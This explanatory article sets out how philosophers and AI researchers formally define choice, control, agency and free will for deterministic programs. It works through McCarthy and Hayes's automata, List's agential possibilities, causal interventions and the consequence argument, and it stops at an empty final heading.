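# How choice, control and agency are defined formally for artificial agents

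## What must a formal definition of choice, control or agency do?

In the everyday sense, a person chooses by picking one of several courses of action, has control when what happens depends on what they do, and shows agency by acting to achieve a goal. A formal definition expresses such a notion in logic or mathematics, precisely enough to apply it to a machine.

Artificial intelligence gave people a practical reason to want such definitions. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to build a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a strategy will achieve its goal. People often decide by comparing the results of the different actions they can take, and McCarthy and Hayes held that an intelligent program must do the same. But a computer's present state and inputs determine what it does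 next. They therefore asked for an exact sense of "can" in which the program could show that it has alternatives to compare "without denying that it is a deterministic machine".

### Three notions at one junction

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction where the left turn leads over a bridge and is usually quicker than the right turn, which follows a longer road. The robot has a choice if someone represents it as choosing among at least two alternatives, called its options. It has control over the delivery time if that time depends on which way it turns. It has agency if it turns the way it does in order to deliver the parcel.

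These can come apart. Suppose the recipient's building stays locked until noon and both routes get the robot there by eleven. The robot still has two options, but no control over when the recipient gets the parcel. Or suppose a fault makes it turn by the toss of a coin. Both roads are still there and the delivery time still depends on the turn, but the robot would toss the same coin if the address moved to the other side of town. It no longer turns left for the sake of the delivery. (Whether it still chooses is something on which definitions differ.)

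MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, draw much the same distinctions using the example of a man watering his lawn. Mr Jones has degrees of freedom because he can turn on his sprinkler or leave it off. He has influence because watering makes the grass greener. He shows adaptation because he waters for that reason, and would probably stop if the grass did not need it. They use these three features as the starting point for a causal account of agents. A decision can be free in their sense even if it has causes and is partly predictable. All three features come in degrees. For example, a thermostat can vary only the output of a heater, and a language model has more influence when millions of people use it than when only its developers do.

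### The program and its designer

Both the robot's program and the engineer who built it have a use for these notions, but they do different work with them.

While the program deliberates at the junction, it has not yet computed which way it will turn. McCarthy and Hayes argue that it may therefore properly consider itself able to do anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve. It also needs this notion of ability afterwards, because to learn from a late delivery it must be able to represent counterfactuals such as "had I turned right, I would have been on time".

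The engineer observes the robot from outside. She can run a copy of its program on the same inputs and find out in advance which way it will turn, so the robot's ignorance gives her no reason to call the other turn possible. She also has different questions. MacDermott and colleagues want a definition that would help people judge whether a trained model is dangerously agentic, design systems that are not agentic, and protect human agency. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, adds that people need to explain what a system did. When they ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction, they want to know why it kept going instead of stopping, and an answer has to mention the alternative.

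Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that definitions of agency vary with people's purposes, and describe agents by a profile of seven capacities instead of seeking a canonical definition. Definitions cannot vary without limit, though, because the designer often supplies the program's options, and the program may be unable to carry them out. If the designer gives a robot a route with a turn its wheels cannot make, the robot can compare its routes correctly, choose that one and get stuck.

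### Tests for a definition

A definition should get the easy cases right before anyone relies on it for hard ones. List takes some easy cases from the law, where judges distinguish a premeditated crime from harm that a sleepwalker causes, and a competent adult from someone who acts under compulsion. He objects to definitions of free will that require choices unconstrained by the laws of nature, because nobody meets that requirement and so it cannot separate the adult from the sleepwalker. Chai and Railton compare a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and starts up when dust gathers with a speck of dust that draughts blow around the same room. The robot has some claim to being an agent and the speck has none, even if their paths look alike, so a definition must consider more than the path.

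Even easy cases can be hard for a definition to get right. Philosophers from Hume to A. J. Ayer analysed "she could have done otherwise" as "she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives a counterexample. Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her two puppies, one blond and one black, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, so on this analysis she could have done so. But she could not have wanted to, so it seems wrong to say that she was able to pick it up. A robot whose code will never select the left turn is a less clear case. The program may need to include that turn among the options it evaluates to reject it, but a designer who wants to know what the robot might do could reasonably leave it out.

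A definition should also not presuppose what it defines. Defining an option as an action the agent is able to choose doesn't explain what being able to choose means. Definitions that explain control by causation risk a less obvious circularity, because some philosophers have explained causation by what human agents can bring about. The modern theory of causation avoids this by using interventions, which are changes that come from outside the system under study. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention "has no essential connection with human action", so a gust of wind that pushes the robot to the left would count as one.

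Finally, someone must be able to compute or check the definition. McCarthy and Hayes reject a theory of knowledge as too vague if people could not, even in principle, construct a program that seeks knowledge in accordance with it. The program approaching the junction must also finish the calculation before it gets there. For a designer, an experiment is enough. She might replace Mr Jones's lawn with a grass that needs less water and see whether he waters it less.

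### Determinism and the positions on free will

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains "fix" as logical entailment, so a complete description of the world at one time, together with the laws, entails its state at every later time. Fatalism is a different thesis, that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. If the robot's parcel were fated to arrive late, it would arrive late by either road, whereas under determinism the arrival time can still depend on which way the robot turns. Determinism also differs from predictability, since no intelligence inside a world like ours could have enough computing power to calculate that world's future. A machine is deterministic if its state and inputs fix its next state, and such a machine could exist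 in a world where atoms behave randomly. McCarthy and Hayes set modern physics aside as irrelevant to the free will problem.

Compatibilism is the view that free choice can exist even if determinism is true. Its defenders have to answer a short argument set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If someone acts of her own free will, she could have done otherwise. If determinism is true, only one future is possible given the actual past and the laws, so nobody could do otherwise, and therefore nobody acts of her own free will. Some compatibilists reject the claim about determinism and look for a sense of "could have done otherwise" that is compatible with determinism, which is also what McCarthy and Hayes wanted for their program. Others deny that freedom needs alternatives at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett cites Martin Luther, who allegedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other",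 though people still regard his stand as free. List disagrees, arguing that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. Compatibilists also have to answer an argument about the source of an action, which does not involve alternatives. If conditions in place before a person's birth were sufficient for everything she does, she is not the ultimate source of any of it.

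Libertarianism about free will, which is unrelated to the political doctrine, is the view that free choice exists and requires determinism to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes how libertarians disagree about what else it requires. Some hold that a free action needs no cause. Others hold that the agent's reasons cause the action but leave a chance, up to the last moment, that it will not happen. A third group holds that the agent causes the action in a way that differs from causation by events. The best-known difficulty for libertarians is luck. Two worlds could match exactly until a person decides whether to steal, and she could then steal in one but not in the other. Nothing about her before that moment would explain the difference, so it seems to be a matter of chance rather than something she controlled.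 The same objection can be raised against a robot that uses a random number generator to steer.

In *Free Will Skepticism in Law and Society*, Caruso, Shaw and Pereboom define scepticism about free will as a family of views that take seriously the possibility that human beings lack the control in action needed to truly deserve blame and praise. Hard determinists say that determinism is true and rules out free will. Few people defend that position today, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018). Successors such as hard incompatibilism, on which people lack this control whether or not determinism is true, are now more common. A sceptic can accept a definition that separates the competent adult from the sleepwalker and still deny that the difference makes anyone deserve punishment. Scepticism therefore threatens the moral conclusions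 people draw from a definition more than the definition's use in engineering.

Compatibilism is the majority view among academic philosophers. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 of them completed. Of those who answered the question about free will, 59.2% accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% the view that there is no free will.

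### Expected utility and interventions

Two pieces of mathematics recur in formal definitions of choice and control, and the junction is enough to introduce both.

Expected utility is a way of scoring options whose results are uncertain. A utility is a number that says how good an outcome is by the agent's own goals. To find the expected utility of an option, the agent takes each way the world might be, multiplies its probability by the utility the option would have there, and adds up the results:

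EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s), summed over the possible states of the world s.

Suppose the road always takes 16 minutes. The bridge takes 10 minutes if its gate is open, and 30 if the gate is shut and the robot has to turn back. The gate is shut on 20% of days. Utility is minus the number of minutes, so the road scores −16 and the bridge scores 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−30) = −14. A robot that maximises expected utility therefore turns left. It would switch to the road if the chance of a shut gate rose above 30%.

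This calculation needs a value for every option, including those the robot will not take. A structural causal model can supply these values. It is a set of equations that says how each variable is determined by its direct causes. Suppose the robot now gets an accurate radio message about the gate. Let G be 1 if the gate is shut and 0 if it is open, M the message, A the turn (1 for left, 0 for right) and T the time in minutes:

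- M = G
- A = 1 − M
- T = 16 − 6A + 20AG

When the gate is shut (G = 1), the message is M = 1, the robot turns right (A = 0) and the trip takes 16 minutes.

To work out what would have happened if it had turned left, we use an intervention, which sets a variable from outside by replacing its equation. The standard notation here is do(A = 1). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that the other equations stay as they were, so we replace A = 1 − M with A = 1 and solve again. The gate is still shut, the message still reports that it is shut, and T is 30.

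The equations contain no randomness, yet they determine what would have happened if the robot had turned left. This only partly achieves what McCarthy and Hayes wanted, because the new value of A comes from outside the robot's program. The philosopher James Woodward treats an intervention as a causal process independent of the other variables in the model, and David Lewis's work suggests thinking of it as a minor "miracle". On either reading, the model shows what would follow from a left turn, but not whether the robot could have made one.

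Intervening also differs from observing. Someone who watches the robot for a year will find that its left turns always lead to 10-minute trips, because it turns left only when the gate is open. If it were forced to turn left every day, its trips would average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 minutes. An observer who took 10 minutes as the effect of turning left would underestimate the average trip over the bridge by 4 minutes.

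All of this depends on which variables the model contains. If the engineer leaves out the gate and fits the model to those observed trips, the left turn will seem to save six minutes every time. Halpern and Pearl point out in *Causes and Explanations* that one event can count as a cause of another in one model and not in a closely related one. They regard this as a feature because it shifts the argument to which model better represents the world. According to MacDermott and colleagues, agency also depends on the model. If Mr Jones's sprinkler broke, he would have no agency relative to a model of the sprinkler and grass, though he might still be able to walk around his garden.

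### List's three conditions

List proposes that a person, an animal or an AI system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions. These conditions also correspond to different tasks for formal definitions.

- **Intentional agency:** it can act in a goal-directed way, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** there are different courses of action that it could take.
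- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

A difference-making cause is a state whose presence or absence makes the difference to whether the effect occurs. In List's example, a committee member's intention to vote "yes" is the difference-making cause of the member's arm going up. The arm would have stayed down without the intention, and would still have gone up with the same intention in other, similar circumstances.

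The condition on agency requires some way of telling whether the robot really has a goal or merely moves as if it had one. The condition on alternatives requires a sense in which the robot could turn the other way even though its program fixes the turn. List finds one by describing the agent at a higher level than its physical or algorithmic details. His condition on causal control requires the turn to depend on what the robot believes and wants, whereas control in the junction example meant that the delivery time depends on the turn. If someone steers the robot by remote control, the delivery time could depend on the turn even though the turn doesn't depend on the robot's beliefs and wants.

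## In what sense can a deterministic program do otherwise?

Anyone who says a deterministic program could have done otherwise must let something vary. McCarthy and Hayes hold the whole system's state fixed and vary the program's outputs. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) holds the agent's beliefs, goals and situation fixed and varies the microscopic details underneath them. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2005) looks instead at the actions a program compares before it acts. All three accounts are compatibilist.

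### Cutting a part's outputs

McCarthy and Hayes represent the world as a system of interacting automata. An automaton is a machine that is in one state at each tick of a clock. Its current state determines the signals it sends, and its current state and the signals it receives together determine its next state. The delivery robot could be one automaton and its surroundings another. If no signals come from outside the system, the starting states of its automata determine everything the system does.

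To find out what one part p can do, they disconnect its output lines and put free inputs in their place, so that any signals at all can come down those lines. The rest of the system works as before. They then write

can(p, π, s)

which means "p can bring about the condition π in the situation s". This is true if some sequence of signals on the free lines would eventually take the system from s to a state in which π holds. The signals that p would actually have sent do not matter.

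Their example has three parts, with states a1, a2 and a3. Each state is a whole number and starts at 0.

- **Part 1** adds the signal from part 2 to its state: a1(t + 1) = a1(t) + s2(t). It sends s1 = 2 when its state is 0, and s1 = 1 otherwise.
- **Part 2** adds signals from both the other parts: a2(t + 1) = a2(t) + s1(t) + 2 × s3(t). It always sends s2 = 1.
- **Part 3** stays at 0 if it is at 0, and otherwise counts up by one at each tick. It sends s3 = 0 when its state is 0, and s3 = 1 otherwise.

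Left alone, the system runs like this:

| Time | a1 | s1 | a2 | a3 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Part 2 is never in state 1. It jumps from 0 to 2 at the first tick, and after that it only goes up.

If we cut the output of part 1 and send 1 down the line at time 0 instead of 2, then a2(1) = 0 + 1 + 2 × 0 = 1. So part 1 can put part 2 in state 1. McCarthy (2000) returned to the example three decades later and added that part 1 can "but won't".

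Part 3 cannot put part 2 in state 1. If we reconnect part 1 and cut the output of part 3, part 1 still sends 2 at time 0. Then a2(1) = 0 + 2 + 2 × s3(0), which is at least 2 for any whole number s3(0) on the free line. Part 2 cannot put itself in state 1 either. Its signal goes only to part 1, and part 2 has already reached state 2 by the time that signal could change anything.

Sending a chosen signal down a cut line is an intervention, here do(s1 = 1) at time 0. A part can bring about a condition if some series of interventions on its outputs would produce it. McCarthy and Hayes also use interventions to define causation. A part caused a condition if changing its output would have prevented it, so part 1 caused part 2 to be in state 2 at time 1.

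Someone who knows every state and equation, and therefore knows that part 1 will send 2, can still work out that sending 1 would have put part 2 in state 1, so the definition does not depend on ignorance. But it does not consider whether part 1 could have sent 1, which part 1's own equation rules out while it is in state 0. So what a part can do, under this definition, depends on its place in the system and not on what is inside it. McCarthy thinks this captures something people care about. He remarks that East Germany did not deny its citizens the kind of free will that some people hope to get from quantum mechanics, but it did deny them choices in his sense.

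The definition needs an addition when signals also arrive from outside the system. Suppose that every morning a road crew closes one of the two roads at the robot's junction and puts up a sign showing which one is closed. The robot has only one chance to choose a road. Can it deliver the parcel?

McCarthy and Hayes offer two answers. In the stricter sense, which they call can-a, a single sequence of outputs must achieve the goal whatever the outside signals are. Neither turn works every morning, so the robot cannot deliver in this sense. In the other sense, can-b, the outputs may depend on the signals the part receives, and the robot can deliver if some automaton in its place would succeed whichever road the crew closed. An automaton that read the sign would succeed, so the robot can deliver in this sense even if it cannot read the sign itself. Without the sign, no automaton could be sure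 of picking the open road, so the robot could not deliver in either sense. In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes did not know which version was preferable, but by 2000 McCarthy expected both to be useful.

### Where to make the cut

It seems odd for a person's abilities to depend on their position and not on what they are like. McCarthy and Hayes make this less odd by dividing the person into several automata and choosing which connection to cut.

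Suppose we cut at a man's joints, so that any sequence of joint movements is available. This works well for asking whether he can fit through a hole. But it also implies that he can run at top speed for an hour or jump over a building, because some sequence of movements would do it. If we cut further in, at the nerves leading to his muscles, the limits of his muscles still apply, so he can no longer jump over the building. He can still ride a unicycle, even if he has never learned, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright.

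To get closer to the everyday sense of "can", McCarthy and Hayes imagine an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the main part of the brain, which holds all the man's knowledge of particular facts and tries to carry the decisions out. Under this division, he cannot dial the President's secret telephone number because he doesn't know it, though he can dial that particular string of digits. McCarthy later conceded that nobody can define an organ of will precisely and that it presumably matches no specific part of the brain, but he kept it as a useful approximation.

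Even this distinction does not cover every use of "cannot". McCarthy and Hayes mention someone who says "I cannot go without saying goodbye" because leaving would hurt a child's feelings. The notion could be narrowed further to cover such cases, but if it were narrowed far enough, a person could do only what they actually do, and the word would be useless. McCarthy and Hayes therefore recommend against looking for a single best notion of "can". People use several, sometimes in the same sentence.

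This helps with two earlier problem cases. A robot whose wheels cannot make a certain turn can make it if we cut at the wheels, but not if we cut where its program sends commands to the motors. The designer should use the second cut to list the program's options. The case of Danielle, who is incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog, is harder. She can pick up the blond puppy if we cut at her nerves. To conclude that she cannot, we have to treat her aversion as something that stands between her decisions and her hand, and cut before it. If the aversion is instead part of how she decides, no cut at the output of her will lets us conclude this.

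### Simple deterministic free will

In the sense just defined, a device that always signals "left" can turn right at the junction just as much as a robot that considers both roads can. McCarthy therefore distinguishes an external aspect of free will, the set of results an agent can achieve, from an introspective aspect, the agent's knowledge of that set, which does depend on what is inside the agent. He illustrates the introspective aspect with the sentence "I can, but I won't", which he credits to four-year-old Sarah McCarthy. In his formal version, an agent can achieve the result of any action possible for it, and it will not perform an action if another possible action has a better result.

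McCarthy later developed this into a theory he called simple deterministic free will. A system has this kind of free will if it decides in two stages. It first works out which actions are possible and what each would lead to, then picks the action whose consequences it most prefers and performs it.

He writes the theory in situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. Result(a, s) is the situation that follows if action a takes place in situation s. A theory made up only of such statements is nondeterministic, because it describes what would follow from each action without settling which action occurs. Two further formulas settle it for an actor with two possible actions, a1 and a2:

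- Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)
- Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = a1 if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)), and a2 otherwise

The first formula means that the actor does whatever it chooses. The second means that it chooses a1 if it prefers the result of a1, and otherwise a2. (An actor with no preference either way therefore does a2, so the formulas always yield exactly one action.)

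McCarthy's example is "greedy John". In situation S0, action A1 would leave John with $2 million and A2 would leave him with $1 million. John prefers any situation in which he has more money, so it follows that A1 occurs. The theory includes the results of both actions, and the formula for Choose needs both, but only A1 ever happens. McCarthy thinks greedy John may be about as simple as a case of free will can get, and he rejects Daniel Dennett's view that free will requires complexity.

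To decide, John compares rough descriptions of results rather than complete states of the world. McCarthy regards inventing good descriptions of this kind as part of the problem of building human-level AI. He also deliberately leaves much out of the theory, including praise, blame and any awareness by the agent that it has choices.

Much behaviour does not involve free will in McCarthy's sense. An animal that blinks when something flies at its eye avoids an injury without comparing the consequences of different actions. It would be exercising free will if it weighed the danger to its eyes before deciding whether to push through some bushes. Practice can also remove free will from an action, because a trained person reacts without comparing consequences.

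McCarthy proposed an experiment to find out whether apes have it. An ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off that side of a shelf. The prize hits a baffle and bounces either to the ape or to a rival. With one baffle, the ape might just learn which way to move the lever for each setting. So the experimenter uses six baffles, all visible to the ape, with two settings each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. She trains the ape on 32 combinations and tests it on the other 32. An ape that had only memorised the training cases would have to guess, and would get about 16 right. If the ape got the new ones right without further trial and error, McCarthy would conclude that it could predict the bounces.

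The details of the apparatus would matter a great deal. For instance, if the last baffle alone decided who got the prize, an ape could succeed by learning to look only at that one. A good result on new combinations rules out memorization, but the ape may be using another shortcut.

This difficulty arises because McCarthy's criterion concerns a system's structure, not its behaviour. The usual program for noughts and crosses looks ahead at the results of its possible moves, so it has simple deterministic free will. But the game has fewer than 3⁹ = 19,683 positions, so a programmer could list the right move for each in a table. A program that looked up its moves in the table would play identically but have no free will. Ken Thompson built programs of this sort for chess endings with five or fewer pieces. The programmer could even fill in the table by running the look-ahead program on every position,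 in which case all the comparing of moves would happen before the game began.

This is a sensible distinction for a designer to make. If she changes the rules of the game, the look-ahead program can use the new rules to find new moves, but the table has to be rebuilt. She can also tell which kind of program she has by reading the code. With a neural network that picks its moves directly, she would have to study what it computes internally, which puts her in much the same position as the experimenter with the ape.

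### Agential possibility

List requires that it be possible for the agent to act otherwise, not merely that the agent considers doing so or would succeed if it tried. He starts from the idea that what counts as possible depends on what we hold fixed.

List draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argued that "can" always carries a qualifier of the form "in view of such and such", which speakers often leave unsaid. In view of the available transport, a traveller can get from London to Paris by plane, train or bus. In view of her bank balance, perhaps she can only take the bus. When people say that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, List thinks they mean in view of his capacities as an agent, rather than in view of the full physical history of the world up to the stabbing.

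A system with four microscopic states can show how his formal account works. Suppose the delivery robot is at the junction and its exact physical state (its microstate) is either w or x. The two microstates differ only in a detail that a description of the robot's beliefs, goals and situation leaves out, such as the exact charge on a steering component. Once the robot is on a road, it stays there.

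| Microstate | Next microstate | Agential state |
|---|---|---|
| w | y | at the junction |
| x | z | at the junction |
| y | y | on the left road |
| z | z | on the right road |

Each microstate has exactly one successor, so the system is deterministic. The last column shows what List calls a supervenience mapping, σ, which assigns one agential state to every microstate. The agential state therefore can't change unless the microstate does. Several microstates can share an agential state, so the microstate can change without changing the agential state.

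A history is a sequence of states over time. One history is accessible from another at time t if the two are the same up to and including t. Something is possible at t if it happens in at least one accessible history. List applies these definitions twice, first to histories of microstates and then to the agential histories that σ produces from them.

At the level of microstates, the only history accessible from w, y, y, … is that history itself, so a right turn is impossible. At the agential level, the histories "junction, left, left, …" and "junction, right, right, …" are the same at time 0 and differ from time 1 onward, so turning left and turning right are each agentially possible for the robot at time 0. Once the robot is on the left road, the second history is no longer accessible because it doesn't match the robot's past.

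List (2023) concludes in *Agential possibilities* that asking whether the world is deterministic makes sense only at a specified level of description. The same system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another.

But coarse descriptions do not always branch. If we change the second row of the table so that x also leads to y, every way of being at the junction leads to the left road, and the robot has no agential alternative. List accepts that people would lack free will in his sense if psychology were deterministic in this way. He thinks this is unlikely, because genes, upbringing and social background explain only part of the variation in how people behave.

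This possibility is much more likely for programs. If our agential description of the robot that always picks the route with the highest expected utility includes its probabilities and utilities, these determine which way it turns, unless there is a tie. Every microstate that realises them leads to the same road, so there is no branching. A program like this has agential alternatives only if the description leaves out something that helps determine its action.

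If the description does leave something out, the robot's turn looks like a fluke, because in the original table the charge on a component determines which way it goes. List replies that we should distinguish what an agent can do from what it would be rational for it to do, as he does with Luther's stand. Decision theory also distinguishes an agent's available options from the rational ones among them. This shows that an agent with open alternatives can act for good reasons, but it doesn't explain why the agent took the option it had reason to take when its agential state left both open. List notes that libertarians face the same challenge.

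The table shows only that agential alternatives are consistent with physical determinism. List argues from the sciences of behaviour that people really have them. Decision theory and game theory give every agent a set of possible actions, and adding or removing an option can change their predictions even if the agent would never choose it. He holds that our best guide to what exists in any domain is the best scientific theory of that domain. On this view, we should believe that agents have options for the same reason we should believe in electrons, which is that our best theories need them.

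List argues in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* that these theories need more than options that the agent imagines, whereas a critic who thought imagined options were enough would be close to McCarthy's picture. List points out that economists distinguish the options available to a consumer from the "consideration set" of those the consumer pays attention to, and the distinction would make no sense if all options were imaginary. He adds that, if options were only imagined, people who deliberate would be systematically mistaken in thinking that they have more than one.

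That last charge is less damaging to McCarthy than it might seem, because the robot's representation of its options may be accurate. When the robot represents a right turn as an option, it represents what would happen if it sent the signal for "right", and it can bring that about in the sense of McCarthy and Hayes. It would be mistaken only if it also believed that nothing in its present state determined which signal it would send.

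### Is the branching only ignorance?

Anyone who could read the robot's microstate at the junction would know which way it was going to turn. A natural objection is that the fork exists only in the minds of people who lack this information. Mapping Ignorance's *Why emergent levels will not save free will (& 2)* (2019) argues against List that even if higher-level laws are as real as physical ones, it does not follow that the indeterminism in those laws is equally real.

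List calls this the most common objection to his view. He replies first that it misses what higher-level indeterminism means. The definition requires only that the agential state does not fix the later agential states, and it doesn't. Pointing out that the microstate does fix them only repeats his starting assumption that the system is deterministic at the lower level. He also thinks that someone who sticks to higher-level facts cannot state the objection.

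List also argues that the objection applies a double standard. Unemployment doesn't appear in quantum mechanics, but nobody concludes that it is unreal. If a well-confirmed theory at some level requires certain possibilities, we should treat them as being as real as anything else it describes. There may also be no fundamental level to appeal to. List and Marcus Pivato showed that an endless descending series of levels, alternating between determinism and indeterminism, is at least coherent.

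These replies establish less than List wants. He is right about the definition, but a critic can use his mapping σ, which connects the levels, to state the objection that w is one way of being at the junction and that w leads to the left road. The dispute is then about which kind of possibility matters when we ask whether the robot could have turned right, and a definition cannot settle that. The comparison with unemployment has a similar gap, because someone can believe that unemployment is real and still think that an economic model leaves next year's rate open only because it omits so much. The endless series of levels is hypothetical, as List himself says.

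List said that his account would fail if determinism at the physical level implied that nobody could do otherwise at the agential level. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) offers a simple probabilistic model meant to show that this implication holds, using assumptions he thinks List is committed to.

McCarthy and Hayes's definition does not make alternatives depend on ignorance, because it holds the complete state of the system fixed and more information would change nothing. It gets alternatives by overriding the equation that governs the part's output. List's account overrides no equation, but it leaves some facts about the robot's state unspecified. Incompatibilists hold both the laws and the complete past fixed, and so find no alternatives in a deterministic world.

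Agential possibilities may be useful to a designer even if they reflect only missing information. Suppose she specifies the robot's beliefs and goals but buys the steering component from a supplier, and the component's charge, which determines the direction of the turn, varies from one unit to the next. She has to plan for both turns, although each robot will make only one of them.

### The chess program

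Chess programs divide McCarthy and List, although both are compatibilists and both think that free will involves choosing among alternatives.

McCarthy writes that a car has no free will, a chess program has a minimal kind and a human being has a lot. The usual chess program, as he describes it, lists the legal moves, scores each by looking at what would follow, and plays the one with the highest score. He ascribes a little free will to it because it considers alternatives. Human players have more because they compare the consequences of different moves in detail, while the program compares only their scores. They also think about the set of moves as a whole. For example, when an opponent has few moves that avoid disaster, a player calls the opponent's position cramped and often tries to cramp it further.

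List considers the same chess program but concludes that it lacks free will. We can describe it as considering its moves and choosing the best, or as a system whose states are positions on the board, with a rule that takes each position to the next. In his view, the second description explains the program's behaviour equally well without mentioning choices. He would ascribe free will to a system only if treating it as an agent that makes choices explains it clearly better than any alternative. The chess program and a thermostat both fail this test, but an AI system so complex that nobody could practically explain it in other terms might pass.

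So McCarthy's test depends on how the program arrives at its move, and List's on what people need in order to explain the move. Greedy John has free will by McCarthy's test but not by List's, since "he does whatever makes him richer" is a complete rule for what he will do. The noughts-and-crosses table fails both tests. A system that never compared consequences would fail McCarthy's test but pass List's if its behaviour were so complicated that people could explain it only by its beliefs and goals.

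List's argument about chess is weaker than his argument about thermostats. Nobody could write out the rule for a full game of chess position by position. In practice, we would say that the program plays whichever move its objective function scores highest, which looks much like the description the rule was supposed to replace. List himself suggests in a footnote that if we need the objective function to define the rule, we may not have eliminated choice. A strong chess program might then pass his test.

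His formal account of alternatives gives a better reason to exclude the chess program. If the agential description includes the position, the objective function and the search method, and the program uses no randomness, then that description determines its move. The agential histories do not branch, so the program could not have played anything else. This reason does not depend on chess being simple, because it would exclude any deterministic system whose beliefs and goals determine what it does, however complex they were.

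McCarthy can accept that the program's move is fixed in this way. He imagines several observers of a chess program. One has superhuman computing power and predicts the program's move by following the electronics. Another gets the same answer by running the program on a second computer. An ordinary chess player can rule out the obviously disastrous moves but may be unable to tell which of two others the program will play. This player's model branches, much as List's agential histories do, and McCarthy calls it a nondeterministic approximation to the program. He does not base the program's free will on this model. The program still compares its moves before playing one, even when an observer can predict which it will play.

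## Does choice need an open future, and could a machine have one?

Libertarians think that McCarthy's and List's accounts leave out something essential to choosing. A person who deliberates sees her past as settled and her future as partly up to her. The philosopher Carl Ginet wrote that "our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past". A robot that compares several roads adds nothing in this sense if its program and inputs determine which way it turns.

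Peter van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, states the free-will thesis as the claim that some agents who are trying to decide between incompatible courses of action are able to perform each of them. His example is a woman who must answer "Yes" or "No" to an important question and can give either answer. Robert Kane, another libertarian, adds that the sources of an action must lie in the agent and not in fate or earlier causes. Van Inwagen objects that additions like this have made "free will" ambiguous. For machines it helps to keep the two requirements separate, because an engineer can easily give a robot an open future without making the robot the source of what it does.

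### The consequence argument

The best-known argument that determinism rules out free will is the consequence argument, which *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (van Inwagen, 1975) helped make famous. If determinism is true, everything we do follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world before anyone was born. Nobody has a choice about either of those, so nobody has a choice about what follows from them, including our own actions.

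Van Inwagen's 1983 version turns this into a proof, which Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, sets out step by step. Write □p for "p is necessarily true", and Np for "p, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p". The operator N obeys two rules:

- **Alpha:** from □p, infer Np.
- **Beta:** from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Alpha is hard to doubt, since nobody has a choice about whether 2 + 2 = 4. Beta also looks plausible. If nobody has a choice about the bridge being shut tonight, or about the parcel being late if the bridge is shut, then it seems that nobody has a choice about the parcel being late.

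Let p0 describe the state of the world in the remote past, l be the conjunction of all the laws of nature, and p be any truth, such as "the engineer went to work today".

1. □((p0 & l) → p), by determinism
2. □(p0 → (l → p)), from 1
3. N(p0 → (l → p)), from 2 by alpha
4. Np0, a premise about the past
5. N(l → p), from 3 and 4 by beta
6. Nl, a premise about the laws
7. Np, from 5 and 6 by beta

Since p could be any truth, nobody has a choice about anything.

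### The untossed coin

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that beta is invalid. They first proved that alpha and beta together imply agglomeration, the rule that lets us infer N(p & q) from Np and Nq. Since p → (q → (p & q)) is a logical truth, alpha lets us put N in front of it. Applying beta twice, to Np and then Nq, gives N(p & q).

They then found a case where agglomeration fails. Suppose someone could toss a coin but doesn't. Let p be "the coin does not fall heads" and q be "the coin does not fall tails". Both are true. Nobody can choose to make the coin fall heads, so Np is true, and for the same reason so is Nq. But the person could have made "p & q" false by tossing the coin, so N(p & q) is false. One of the two rules must therefore be wrong, and since alpha holds, it must be beta.

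Van Inwagen repaired the argument by changing what N means. He calls a truth untouchable if no human being has ever been able to do something such that, had they done it, the truth *might* have been false. If the person had tossed the coin, it might have fallen heads. So "the coin does not fall heads" is not untouchable, and the counterexample fails.

Hausmann argues that beta is valid on this new reading, which is equivalent to one that Michael Huemer proposed. On Huemer's reading, a truth is untouchable if it would still have been true whatever anyone had done, out of all the things they were able to do. If p and "if p then q" would both still have been true whatever anyone did, then q would still have been true too. Van Inwagen is less sure of the new rule than he once was of the old one, but the reasoning seems sound.

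In his 2025 version, van Inwagen still relies on the two premises and states them as claims about possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The claims concern every world that might have been actual if someone had done something they were able to do. He assumes that each of these worlds has our laws and shares at least one momentary state with our world. If our world is deterministic, no other world does both, so the only such world is the actual one. He calls these assumptions substantive metaphysical theses and does not expect to convince anyone who rejects them.

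### Would have, had he chosen to

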